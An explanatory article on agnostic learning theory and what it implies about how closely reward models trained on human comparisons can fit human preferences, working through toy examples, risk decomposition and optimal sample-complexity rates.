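# What agnostic learning theory says about the best achievable fit to human values

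## Learning a preference that the model cannot represent

Agnostic learning is a branch of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples. The learner must pick one function from a fixed set without knowing whether the set contains the true function. The tutorial abstract *Agnostic Learning* characterises the field by its weak assumptions about the true function. Since the set may not contain that function, a learner succeeds if it comes close to the best function in the set.

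The theory applies to learning human preferences. Developers of chatbots show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a model to predict the choice. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys the procedure for statisticians and describes the human choices as noisy, subjective and varying between people. Such choices may not follow any rule the model can represent. How closely a trained system can match what people want therefore depends partly on how well a learner can do when the choices don't follow such a rule.

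### A comparison as a data point

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The person giving feedback preferred GPT-4's answer.

In learning theory terms, the input $x$ is a prompt with two answers, A and B, and the label $y$ is a person's choice between them. A comparison is one input with its label. Each comparison is drawn independently from an unknown distribution $D$, which describes both how often each input appears and how likely people are to choose each answer. The same input can therefore receive different labels. If people choose A 70% of the time on some input, any function that always predicts the same label for that input will be wrong on it at least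 30% of the time.

The designer fixes a model class $H$, the set of all functions that the model can represent. For a neural network, $H$ contains one function for every setting of the weights. The risk of a function $h$ is its chance of predicting a fresh comparison wrongly, and the best-in-class risk $L^*$ is the lowest risk in $H$:

$$L(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x) \neq y], \qquad L^* = \min_{h \in H} L(h).$$

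### The realizable case and the agnostic case

As a toy example of the difference, suppose the model's only input is $t$, how many words longer answer A is than answer B. Its class consists of threshold rules, each of which predicts A whenever $t \geq a$ for some fixed number $a$. We also assume that $t$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −300 and 300.

Anna always prefers the longer answer. The threshold $a = 0$ predicts all her choices (ties aside), so the true function belongs to the class and the problem is realizable. The lecture notes *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) define a distribution as realizable when some function in the class has zero loss on it. The learner's task is then to find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a function $\hat h$ whose risk is at most $\varepsilon$.

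Ben also prefers the longer answer, unless it is more than 200 words longer, in which case Ben picks the shorter one. Ben always follows this rule, but no threshold reproduces these choices. The best threshold is still $a = 0$, which fails whenever the two lengths differ by more than 200 words, as they do in a third of comparisons. So $L^* = 1/3$, and more data will not produce a better threshold. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation, in which every input has one definite label but the labelling rule lies outside the class. Ben's choices contain no noise, though people often attribute a model's residual errors to it.

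The agnostic definition covers Anna, Ben and people who do waver. A learner agnostically learns $H$ if, for every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some number of comparisons is enough to make

$$\Pr\left[\,L(\hat h) \leq L^* + \varepsilon\,\right] \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how much the learned function's error may exceed that of the best function in the class, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of exceeding that margin. The number of comparisons may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $H$, but the same number must suffice for every distribution $D$.

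The guarantee is relative to the class $H$, because "correct", as Sutherland explains it, means "the best possible loss in $H$". With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a learner succeeds even if it returns a rule that is wrong on 34% of Ben's choices. A more extreme class contains just two functions, "always predict A" and "always predict B". If the designer shuffles the order of the answers, both functions have a risk of one half, so a learner can return either one and meet the guarantee without looking at any data.

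A proof of agnostic learnability is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a system will end up close to human preferences. How close it gets also depends on $L^*$, which varies with the people and the model class and must be measured or bounded separately. A large $L^*$ does not show that the class is poor, because $L^*$ also rises when people answer the same question differently. The next section separates these two causes.

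### Where the definitions came from

The realizable version came first. In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) considered programs that recognise whether a concept applies to some data. He called a class of programs learnable if, for any program in the class, an algorithm could find a close approximation with high probability in a feasible number of steps. Both the target and the learner's output had to be in the class. Researchers now call this framework PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ bounds the probability of failure and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error. Valiant used a single parameter for both.

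David Haussler generalised the framework in 1992 using statistical decision theory. In his version, inputs and outcomes come from an arbitrary joint distribution, and the learner tries to find the rule in a chosen set with the lowest expected loss. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), Kearns, Schapire and Sellie built on that model and asked which of these problems an algorithm can solve quickly. They criticised the PAC model for strong assumptions about the target that practitioners rarely make. Practitioners search a limited set of functions for the best approximation, which may still have a large error if the target is too complex. Kearns and his colleagues chose the word "agnostic" because its root means "not known".

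Kearns and colleagues kept one assumption, that the examples are independent. Preference data may not be independent, for instance when one person rates many answers in a sitting. The core definition of agnostic learning has hardly changed since. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) uses the same definition, in which the distribution is arbitrary and the learner competes with the best function in a prescribed class.

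### Choosing the function with the fewest mistakes

The obvious way to learn agnostically is to pick the function in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Suppose Ben has made six choices:

| Extra words in answer A ($t$) | −250 | −100 | −40 | 60 | 150 | 260 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's choice | A | B | B | A | A | B |

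A threshold anywhere between −40 and 60 misclassifies two of the six choices, the ones at the two ends. Every other threshold misclassifies at least three, so the learner returns something like $a = 0$.

This works if the training error is an honest guide to the risk for all functions in the class at once. Write $L_S(h)$ for the share of mistakes that $h$ makes on the sample, $h^*$ for the best function in the class, and suppose that $L_S(h)$ lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $L(h)$ for every $h$ in $H$. Then

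$$L(\hat h) \leq L_S(\hat h) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \leq L_S(h^*) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \leq L(h^*) + \varepsilon = L^* + \varepsilon.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat h$ makes the fewest training mistakes of any function in the class, including $h^*$. The outer steps follow from the supposition. Kearns and colleagues give a slightly more general form of this argument, and it holds even if the truth is not in $H$.

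If a class of functions is very rich, some function in it will fit the sample by luck and fail elsewhere. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures this richness as the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels.

Sutherland (2025) works out the VC dimension of thresholds on a line in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*. For the single input $t = 0$, the threshold $a = -1$ gives the label A and the threshold $a = 1$ gives the label B, so the class can produce both labels. For any two inputs, such as 50 and 100, no threshold can label the smaller one A and the larger one B, because a rule that predicts A at one input also predicts A at every larger input. The class cannot produce all four labelings of any pair, so its VC dimension is 1.

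Sutherland also shows that linear rules, which take a weighted sum of $d$ features and predict from its sign, have VC dimension $d$. In practice, a simple preference model works much like this. It scores each answer by a weighted sum of features that a language model computes, and it predicts a choice from the difference between the two answers' features. Liu and colleagues list 768 features for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If the features are held fixed, the VC dimension of the class is at most the number of features. Developers often train the rest of the network as well, which makes the class much richer.

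For predictions scored only as right or wrong, a class is learnable in the realizable sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the same condition determines whether it is agnostically learnable. The same classes therefore remain learnable without the assumption that the truth is in the class, but the learner is only guaranteed a loss close to $L^*$ instead of close to zero.

This result also rules out removing misfit by letting $H$ contain every function, because over infinitely many possible inputs that class has infinite VC dimension. Any labels on the comparisons already seen are compatible with any labels on the rest, so the data alone give no reason to prefer one prediction over another. The learner must therefore restrict $H$, and any restriction may exclude the true preference.

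### Learners that step outside the class

A proper learner, such as empirical risk minimisation, must output a function from the class it competes with. An improper learner may output any function, but its guarantee is still relative to the best function in the class. Kearns and colleagues allowed for this in their model by separating the functions that the learner may output from the "touchstone" class against which it is judged.

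Ben-David and colleagues use an improper learner that finds the rule with the fewest training mistakes and follows it, except on inputs that appeared in training, where it repeats the recorded label. For someone as consistent as Ben, the recorded labels are always right. If some comparisons recur often enough, the combined rule will have a lower risk than any threshold, and so below $L^*$.

Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose error bound no other learner can improve by more than a constant factor across all problems. This learner is generally improper, meaning that it can output functions outside the class. $L^*$ is a lower bound on error only for functions in the class, so an argument that a system cannot learn some preference because a certain class cannot represent it has to show that the system's output stays within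 that class.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually restrict the class in a particular way. A reward model gives each answer a single score, $r(x, A)$ for answer A to prompt $x$, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns scores into probabilities of choice:

$$\Pr[\text{A preferred to B} \mid x] = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

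The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95%. Because predictions depend only on differences, adding 10 to every score changes none of them, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

Developers fit the model by looking for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. It is still empirical risk minimisation, but instead of counting mistakes, it gives each comparison a loss of $-\log \sigma(\text{winner's score} - \text{loser's score})$, which is about 0.31 if the winner led by 1 and 1.31 if it trailed by 1. The agnostic guarantee still holds as long as the scores are bounded, with $L^*$ now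 standing for the lowest expected value of this loss. But when the truth is outside the class, the function with the lowest logistic loss may not be the one with the fewest wrong predictions.

Real preferences can depart from the formula even when people rank the answers consistently, because their choice probabilities may not follow the logistic curve. This distorts the fitted scores, but some scoring function could still predict the more common choice on every pair. A worse departure is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons.

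A reward model that gives each answer a single score cannot represent Ben's preferences. Among answers of 100, 220 and 340 words to the same prompt, Ben prefers 220 words to 100 and 340 to 220, since each is only 120 words longer. But Ben prefers 100 words to 340, because a difference of 240 words is too much. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all three. If the three pairs come up equally often, every scoring function gets at least one in three wrong. Scoring by word count already reaches that minimum, so even a network with a trillion weights can't do better if it outputs one score per answer.

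*Mind the Gap* (2026), which analyses preference learning in the agnostic setting, concludes more generally that no model with a single score per answer can capture cyclic preferences perfectly. A classifier that takes both answers as input can represent Ben's preferences exactly, so the problem is realizable for that larger class. But *Mind the Gap* points out that such methods effectively give up on reward modelling, and with it the single score that developers train their chatbots to raise.

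## Stating a claim about the gap and splitting it into parts

The claim that a system can never match Ben's cyclic preferences is true for models that give each answer a single score, but false for classifiers that see both answers. Nobody can test such a claim until its author specifies the model class, the target, the distribution of inputs and the loss.

Authors often leave some of these unspecified. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training AI systems on reward models learned from users. Their proposal depends partly on the assumption that "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". They restricted the target to a single user and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. But the assumption doesn't specify a model class beyond "enough model capacity", which inputs matter, or what accuracy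 would be sufficient. This is normal for a research agenda, but it means no error rate could contradict the assumption as stated.

### The four choices

Clara is shown a longer and a shorter answer to each question and picks one. She prefers the longer answer to factual questions and the shorter answer to personal ones. Seventy percent of the questions are factual. She clicks the wrong button in 10% of comparisons, whatever the question, which reverses the label. The model class contains only two rules, "always longer" and "always shorter", and the loss is the share of wrong predictions.

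"Always longer" is wrong on 10% of the factual questions and 90% of the personal ones, so its risk is

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34.$$

The risk of "always shorter" is 0.66, so $L^* = 0.34$. Changing any one of the four choices changes this number:

| Change | $L^*$ | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | Always longer |
| Target: the choices Clara meant to make | 0.30 | Always longer |
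| Model class: rules may depend on the type of question | 0.10 | Longer if factual, shorter if personal |
| Input distribution: half the questions are factual | 0.50 | Either of the two |
| Loss: a mistake on a personal question counts three times | 0.72 | Always shorter |

The 0.72 is on a different scale from the other values because a single mistake can now have a loss of 3. The new loss function also changes which rule is best.

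The choice of target matters even more with more than one person. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. Suppose 70% of users always prefer it and 30% never do. A model that predicts a random user's choice without being told who the user is will be wrong at least 30% of the time. A model can be right every time if the target is the majority's choice, or if the target is each user's own choice and the model is told who the user is. A developer might instead aim for what users would want on reflection, though their choices may not reveal it.

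Even "the majority's choice" depends on whose answers count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets of human feedback in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they removed the people who answered most inconsistently, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model that perfectly matched either majority would therefore disagree with the other on almost a fifth of the prompts.

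The input distribution determines what more data can achieve. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructed a problem in which labels are coin flips on one kind of input and are all determined by a single hidden fact on the other. A learner that only sees the coin flips learns nothing about the hidden fact, however many labels it gets, but one example of the other kind reveals it. For instance, if Clara has no preference between answers to trivia questions but always wants blunt medical advice, a million comparisons on trivia will not show that she wants the blunt advice. Young also calculated that if the informative inputs are rare, making up a share $\eta$ of the data, a developer needs on the order of $1/\eta$ examples before learning much. So anyone who says that more data will not help has to specify the distribution the data would come from.

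The loss also has to be stated carefully, because developers usually train on the logistic loss and report the share of wrong predictions. *Mind the Gap* proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to the best logistic loss in its class and still rank answers wrongly. The proof uses a pair of answers so similar that every function in the class gives them nearly the same score. Suppose the scores can differ by at most 0.01. A function that ranks the pair correctly by that margin has a logistic loss of 0.688, and one that ranks it wrongly by the same margin has a loss of 0.698. The losses are almost equal, even though the share of wrong predictions on this pair rises from 0% to 100%. A guarantee for the logistic loss therefore doesn't automatically apply to the share of wrong predictions.

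The word "irreducible" has no definite meaning until someone fixes all four choices. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) points out that researchers disagree about how to use it. Some count the limits of a model class as irreducible because infinite data would not remove them. But a different class might remove them, as Clara's class does when it allows rules that depend on the type of question.

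### Splitting the risk

Once the four choices are fixed, the risk splits into parts that have different remedies. Let $\eta(x)$ now stand for the probability that the person picks answer A on input $x$. The best possible prediction on $x$ is the more likely choice, which is wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$. The noise floor, or Bayes risk, is the average of this over all inputs:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\big[\min(\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x))\big].$$

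No function of the given inputs has a risk below $L_0$. For Clara, predicting the more likely choice is wrong 10% of the time on every question, so $L_0 = 0.10$.

For any learned function $\hat h$, we can add and subtract $L_0$ and $L^*$:

$$L(\hat h) = \underbrace{L_0}_{\text{noise floor}} + \underbrace{(L^* - L_0)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{(L(\hat h) - L^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

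This identity holds for any data and any model class. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) derives such splits as telescoping sums, in which neighbouring terms cancel. The noise floor and the approximation error are never negative. The estimation error is also never negative if $\hat h$ belongs to the class, but an improper learner may choose $\hat h$ from outside the class and can have a risk below $L^*$, which makes the estimation error negative.

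Clara's approximation error is $0.34 - 0.10 = 0.24$. It comes entirely from the personal questions, which make up 30% of the total. On these, "always longer" is wrong 90% of the time, which is 80 percentage points more than the achievable 10%, so they contribute $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$.

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use "approximation error" for all of $L^*$, including the noise floor, and note in a footnote that other authors subtract it. By their definition, Clara's approximation error is 0.34. A reader who takes that number as the benefit of a better model will overestimate the benefit by 0.10.

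The estimation error depends on the data. Suppose the learner has 25 comparisons and picks the rule that agrees with more of them. Each comparison agrees with "always shorter" with probability 0.34, and the wrong rule wins if at least 13 of the 25 do. The binomial distribution gives this a probability of 4.8%. The wrong rule then costs an extra $0.66 - 0.34 = 0.32$, so the average estimation error is $0.048 \times 0.32 \approx 0.015$. The expected risk is

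$$0.10 + 0.24 + 0.015 = 0.355.$$

The 0.015 is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. In any single training run, the estimation error is either 0 or 0.32. More comparisons would make the 0.32 error less likely, but they would not reduce the other 0.34.

### What changes when the class or the input changes

If the rules may depend on the type of question, the class has four members and one of them matches what Clara wants. $L^*$ falls to 0.10 and the approximation error disappears. With the same 25 comparisons, the average estimation error also falls, to about 0.002. The learner rarely picks the wrong rule because 90% of the labels within each type of question agree.

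A larger class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, as Bottou and Bousquet describe in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Clara's estimation error fell instead because the class is still tiny and the added rule fits so much better.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that for very flexible classes, such as deep neural networks, it is safe to assume that the best function in the class is close to the best possible function. Almost all of the remaining error would then come from noise or lack of data. For preference models, whether this assumption holds depends on the form of the output as well as the size of the network, as Ben's cycle shows.

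The noise floor depends on what the input contains. Suppose the developer recorded the two answers and their lengths but not the questions, and that the answers give no hint of what the question was. The model then cannot tell factual questions from personal ones. Clara appears to choose the longer answer 66% of the time at random, so the noise floor is 0.34 and the approximation error is zero. Clara's behaviour and the model's mistakes are unchanged, but 0.24 of the risk has moved from the approximation error to the noise floor. A richer class would no longer lower the risk, so the developer would have to record the questions to reduce it.

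This is why Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce noise, although noise is often called irreducible. However, a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. For example, recording who made each choice can make disagreement between people predictable, but the developer then needs enough comparisons from each person.

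### Where computing power enters

With two rules, a learner can simply count the mistakes of each. A neural network's class is far too large for that, and training may end at a function that makes more mistakes than necessary. Let $\hat h$ be the function with the fewest training mistakes and $\tilde h$ the one that the algorithm actually returns. The last part of the identity then splits again:

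$$L(\tilde h) - L^* = \underbrace{\big(L(\hat h) - L^*\big)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{\big(L(\tilde h) - L(\hat h)\big)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

Bottou and Bousquet introduced the second term, the optimisation error, to account for approximate training. It can have trivial causes, such as a bug or a run that ended too early. The computational gap is the part that remains whichever fast algorithm is used, so a large optimisation error in one run is not evidence of one. The optimisation error can also be negative, because a function that makes a few more training mistakes sometimes does better on fresh data.

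Minimising the training error exactly is often a waste of effort, since the training error is only an estimate of the risk. Bottou and Bousquet distinguish problems limited by the number of examples from problems limited by computing time. When time is the limit, a rough optimiser that gets through more examples can reach a lower risk than a precise one. They analysed four training methods for linear models and found that stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each example, was among the worst at minimising the training loss but among the best at reaching a low risk in a given time. A developer with a few hundred expensive human comparisons is usually limited by the number of examples, and more computing time would not make up for the missing data.

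Theorists often replace the identity with an upper bound. The review *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far the expected risk exceeds the noise floor by the sum of the approximation error, a statistical term and the average optimisation error. The optimisation error is the excess in training loss, and the statistical term is twice the expected largest difference between training loss and true risk across all functions in the class. A small bound proves that the gap is small, but if the bound is large, the true gap may still be far below it.

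### What the noise floor contains

The noise in Clara's case consists of slips, and a model that ignored them would serve her better than one that copied them. Real comparisons also vary for other reasons, and in many cases the model has not failed.

People may be indifferent between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied chatbots that draw on a user's personal history. Participants compared answers to their own past questions and rated the two answers as about the same in 148 of 821 judgments (18%). If the form had forced them to choose and they had picked at random, these ties would have added 9 percentage points to the noise floor. But a wrong prediction on a tie does no harm, because the person likes both answers equally well.

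People may also disagree for good reasons. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces disagreement between annotators to ambiguous wording, differences of interpretation and differences in values. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) therefore filters out logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases in which, say, two people agree on which answer is better but one calls the worse answer "normal" and the other calls it "bad".

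Ghafouri and colleagues go further and doubt that every label expresses a preference. An annotator who has no view on a routine greeting still has to rate it, and may rate it differently next time. On an unfamiliar moral question, people may construct a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The form can also distort answers. Depending on the cause, the developer might discard the labels on greetings, rephrase the moral question or repair the form. If people really hold different values, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend keeping their labels and using methods that represent the disagreement.

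Asking people the same question again helps to separate these cases, though not completely. Two annotators may understand "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers the second time, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

Repetition can also give a rough estimate of the noise floor. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same pairs again after three days, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Ignoring ties, suppose each choice has the same probability $e$ of coming out reversed, independently each time. The two sessions then agree with probability

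$$(1-e)^2 + e^2,$$

which is 0.68 if $e = 0.2$. But the participants might instead have been fully consistent on 36% of the pairs and have tossed a coin on the other 64%. The sessions would again agree 68% of the time ($0.36 + 0.32$), but the noise floor would be 32% instead of 20%.

The difference matters for judging that study's reward model, which was wrong on 27.2% of test comparisons. The test included only comparisons in which people had called one answer much better, and on such comparisons 34 of 46 repeated judgments agreed. The same two calculations give a noise floor of 15% or 26%. The model's error could therefore be almost entirely noise, or more than two-fifths of it could have other causes. With only 46 repeats, the agreement rate is also too uncertain to show how much of the error is noise.

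A better model gives firmer evidence that some error isn't noise, because no function's risk can be below the noise floor. In the same study, existing reward models were wrong on an average of 41.2% of comparisons, and the new model was wrong on 27.2%. So about 14 percentage points of the existing models' error, up to sampling error, were not noise from users' inconsistency.

### Telling the parts apart

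Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend starting with the training error. If it is high and the learner has found the function with the fewest training mistakes, then $L^*$ is probably high too. A heuristic training algorithm may have missed a better function, and restarting it from different random initial settings sometimes finds one.

We learn much less from a low training error. If the sample is small compared with the VC dimension of the class, the learner may fit every label even though $L^*$ is 1/4. The developer should then train on more and more data and plot the error on both the training comparisons and fresh ones. If the VC dimension is finite and the learner minimises training mistakes, both curves approach $L^*$ as the data grow.

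For Clara and the original two rules, both curves would level off at 0.34, and they would do the same if the developer had thrown away the questions. The curves therefore estimate $L^*$, but not how much of it is noise. To find that out, the developer has to repeat comparisons or try a richer class on the same inputs.

| Part | Clara's value | What reduces it | Typical symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
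| Noise floor | 0.10 | Richer inputs, such as the question or the person's identity; clearer questions; a "no preference" option | People give different answers to the same comparison |
| Approximation error | 0.24 | A richer or different model class | Training and fresh error level off together, and a richer class does better on the same inputs |
| Estimation error | 0.015 on average | More comparisons from the relevant inputs; sometimes a smaller class | Fresh error is well above training error and falls as data are added |
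| Computational gap | 0 | More computation, if the time needed is within reach; otherwise an easier class or extra assumptions about the data | Training error stays high although the class contains a better function |

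## How much of the gap more comparisons would remove

More comparisons reduce only the estimation error, the part of the risk above $L^*$. It was just 0.015 for Clara because her model had only two rules. It can be much larger for richer classes, and until August 2026 nobody knew the best rate at which a learner can reduce it for every value of $L^*$.

### The optimal rate

Mathiasen and colleagues settled the question. For a class of VC dimension $d$ and $n$ randomly drawn comparisons, their learner satisfies

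$$L(\hat h) - L^* \;\leq\; C\big(\sqrt{L^* s} + s\big), \qquad s = \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the distribution. $C$ is a fixed number. A lower bound that goes back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi has the same form with a smaller constant. For any learner, proper or improper, there is a class of VC dimension $d$ and a distribution on which the excess risk is at least that large with probability at least $\delta$. Nobody can therefore improve the rate for all problems at once, although many individual problems are easier.

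Both terms grow with $s$, which combines the richness of the class and the required confidence. Requiring more confidence adds relatively little to $s$ when the class is rich. If $d$ is 1,000, for example, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million only raises the logarithm from 3 to 14.

The second term is the error from learning with limited data, which is present even when the class contains a perfect function. It is proportional to $1/n$, so ten times as much data reduces it to a tenth. The first term is zero if $L^* = 0$. Otherwise it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times as much data reduces it only to just under a third.

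Ignoring constants and $\delta$, an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{L^* d}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. With $d = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 100,000 if $L^* = 0$ and about 2.5 million if $L^* = 0.25$. The two terms are equal when $L^* = \varepsilon$, so the cheaper rate is only guaranteed if the best function's error is no larger than about the margin the developer is aiming for.

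| Comparisons ($d = 1000$) | Excess risk if $L^* = 0$ | Excess risk if $L^* = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

In the right-hand column, the total risk is 0.25 higher than the number shown. A developer with 100,000 comparisons would have a risk of about 0.31. Unlimited data would remove 0.06 of that, leaving 0.25.

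### Why misfit can cost $1/\varepsilon^2$

Suppose a learner must choose between the best rule in the class and a second rule whose risk is 0.01 higher. In the realizable case the best rule is never wrong, so the learner can reject the second rule after a single mistake. The second rule is wrong on 1% of comparisons, so the chance that it makes no mistakes on 300 comparisons is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

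If the best rule also makes mistakes, the learner has to count them. Only comparisons on which the two rules disagree affect the count, and on each of those exactly one rule is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of such comparisons. After $n$ comparisons the best rule leads by $n\varepsilon$ on average, but chance moves the lead up or down by about $\sqrt{nq}$. The lead is larger than this fluctuation once

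$$n > \frac{q}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Each disagreement is a mistake by one of the two rules, so the rate $q$ at which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their risks, $2L^* + \varepsilon$. This bound explains the factor $L^*$ in the first term. With $L^* = 0.25$ and $q = 0.5$, the learner needs about 13,500 comparisons, instead of 300, to pick the better rule with 95% confidence.

The hardest problems contain many choices that are nearly coin flips. Sutherland explains that the proof of the agnostic lower bound uses inputs whose labels are close enough to 50–50 that finding the more common label takes many samples, but far enough from it that choosing the wrong one noticeably increases the error.

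A large $L^*$ doesn't always make learning this slow. Ben's best threshold is wrong on a third of his choices, but moving it from 0 to 6 words changes only 1% of the predictions, and all of the changed predictions become wrong. So $q = \varepsilon$, and about $1/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough. The same is true of Clara's slips if her model may use the type of question. When the correct rule and a rival disagree, the correct rule matches her answer 90% of the time, so $\varepsilon = 0.8q$ and about $1.25/\varepsilon$ comparisons are enough. Learning is slow when two rules disagree often and are right almost equally often.

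### From rates to actual sample sizes

The constant in Mathiasen and colleagues' theorem is $2 \cdot 10^8$. Taken literally, the theorem requires about $10^{23}$ comparisons when $d = 1000$, $L^* = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It describes how the required number of comparisons scales, but no developer could use it to plan a dataset.

Sutherland's notes contain bounds with explicit and much smaller constants. For the same $d$ and $\varepsilon$ and 99% confidence, about 280 million comparisons are enough, whatever the distribution, for the learner that picks the function with the fewest training mistakes. With fewer than about 31,000, no learner can give that guarantee. The true worst-case requirement lies between these numbers, which differ by a factor of 9,000, so the figure of 2.5 million is only a rough guide. The rates are more useful for judging how the requirement grows. Halving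 the excess risk takes about twice the data if $L^* = 0$, but about four times as much if $L^*$ is large compared with $\varepsilon$.

### What a better learner could save

Picking the function with the fewest training mistakes is not quite optimal. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) proves that on some problems, every proper learner (one that must choose a function from the class), including this one, has an excess risk larger than the optimal rate by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$. This holds when $L^*$ is below some constant but not too close to zero.

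The hard case has about $d/L^*$ inputs, and the correct label is A on all of them. Every function in the class predicts B on exactly $d$ inputs. A proper learner must choose one of these functions, so it does best by choosing the one whose $d$ errors fall on the inputs that come up least often. An improper learner can choose a function outside the class, so it can predict A everywhere and make no errors.

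To make up for this factor, a proper learner needs $\ln(1/L^*)$ times as much data. The formula gives 4.6 times as much at $L^* = 0.01$ but only 1.4 times as much at $L^* = 0.25$. Even good models are often wrong on preference data, so a cleverer learning rule would save little data by removing this factor.

Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy also built an improper learner that avoids the penalty except when $L^*$ is very small. It trains pairs of nearly optimal functions that disagree on some inputs. On the inputs where every pair agrees, the learning problem is easier than the original. A separate function handles the other inputs, which are rare.

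Mathiasen and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a different method. They start with $n$ comparisons, hide one label and ask the learner to predict it from the rest. Each possible labelling of the $n$ inputs is a corner of an $n$-dimensional cube, and hiding a label leaves two neighbouring corners to choose between. They proved that a learner can fix all these choices in advance so that, on every labelling, hiding each label in turn produces at most

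$$k + 120\sqrt{dk} + 7202\,d$$

wrong predictions, where $k$ is the number of mistakes that the best function in the class makes on that labelling. The coefficient of $k$ has to be exactly 1. If it were 1.1, the learner's error could stay 10% above $L^*$ however much data it had.

The full learner averages such predictions over growing portions of the data. It then uses about a third of the comparisons to choose a cut-off that turns the average into a definite prediction. It doesn't need $L^*$ or $\delta$ as inputs. But the cube has $2^n$ corners, so the theorem describes only how much a learner can extract from the data and doesn't show that a computer could do it quickly.

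A developer may reduce the number of comparisons further by choosing which ones to ask for. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a threshold learned from noiseless answers. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random questions, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ with binary search, which halves the range of possible thresholds with each question. For someone like Anna and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 7 questions instead of roughly 100. But simple binary search relies on every answer being correct. Someone who answers wrongly 10% of the time gets all seven questions right only 48% of the time, and one early mistake can send the search into the wrong half.

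### When people answer consistently

If a person always gives the same answer to the same question, the learner can memorise it. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much this helps when the person's rule lies outside the class. The answer depends on the diameter $K$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which two of its functions disagree. If $K$ is finite, the learner needs at most about

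$$\frac{K^{1/3} d^{2/3}}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $\delta$. Some classes really do need that many.

For thresholds on whole-number length differences from −300 to 300, $K$ is 601 and $d$ is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 840 comparisons for any consistent person, compared with 10,000 from the general rate $d/\varepsilon^2$.

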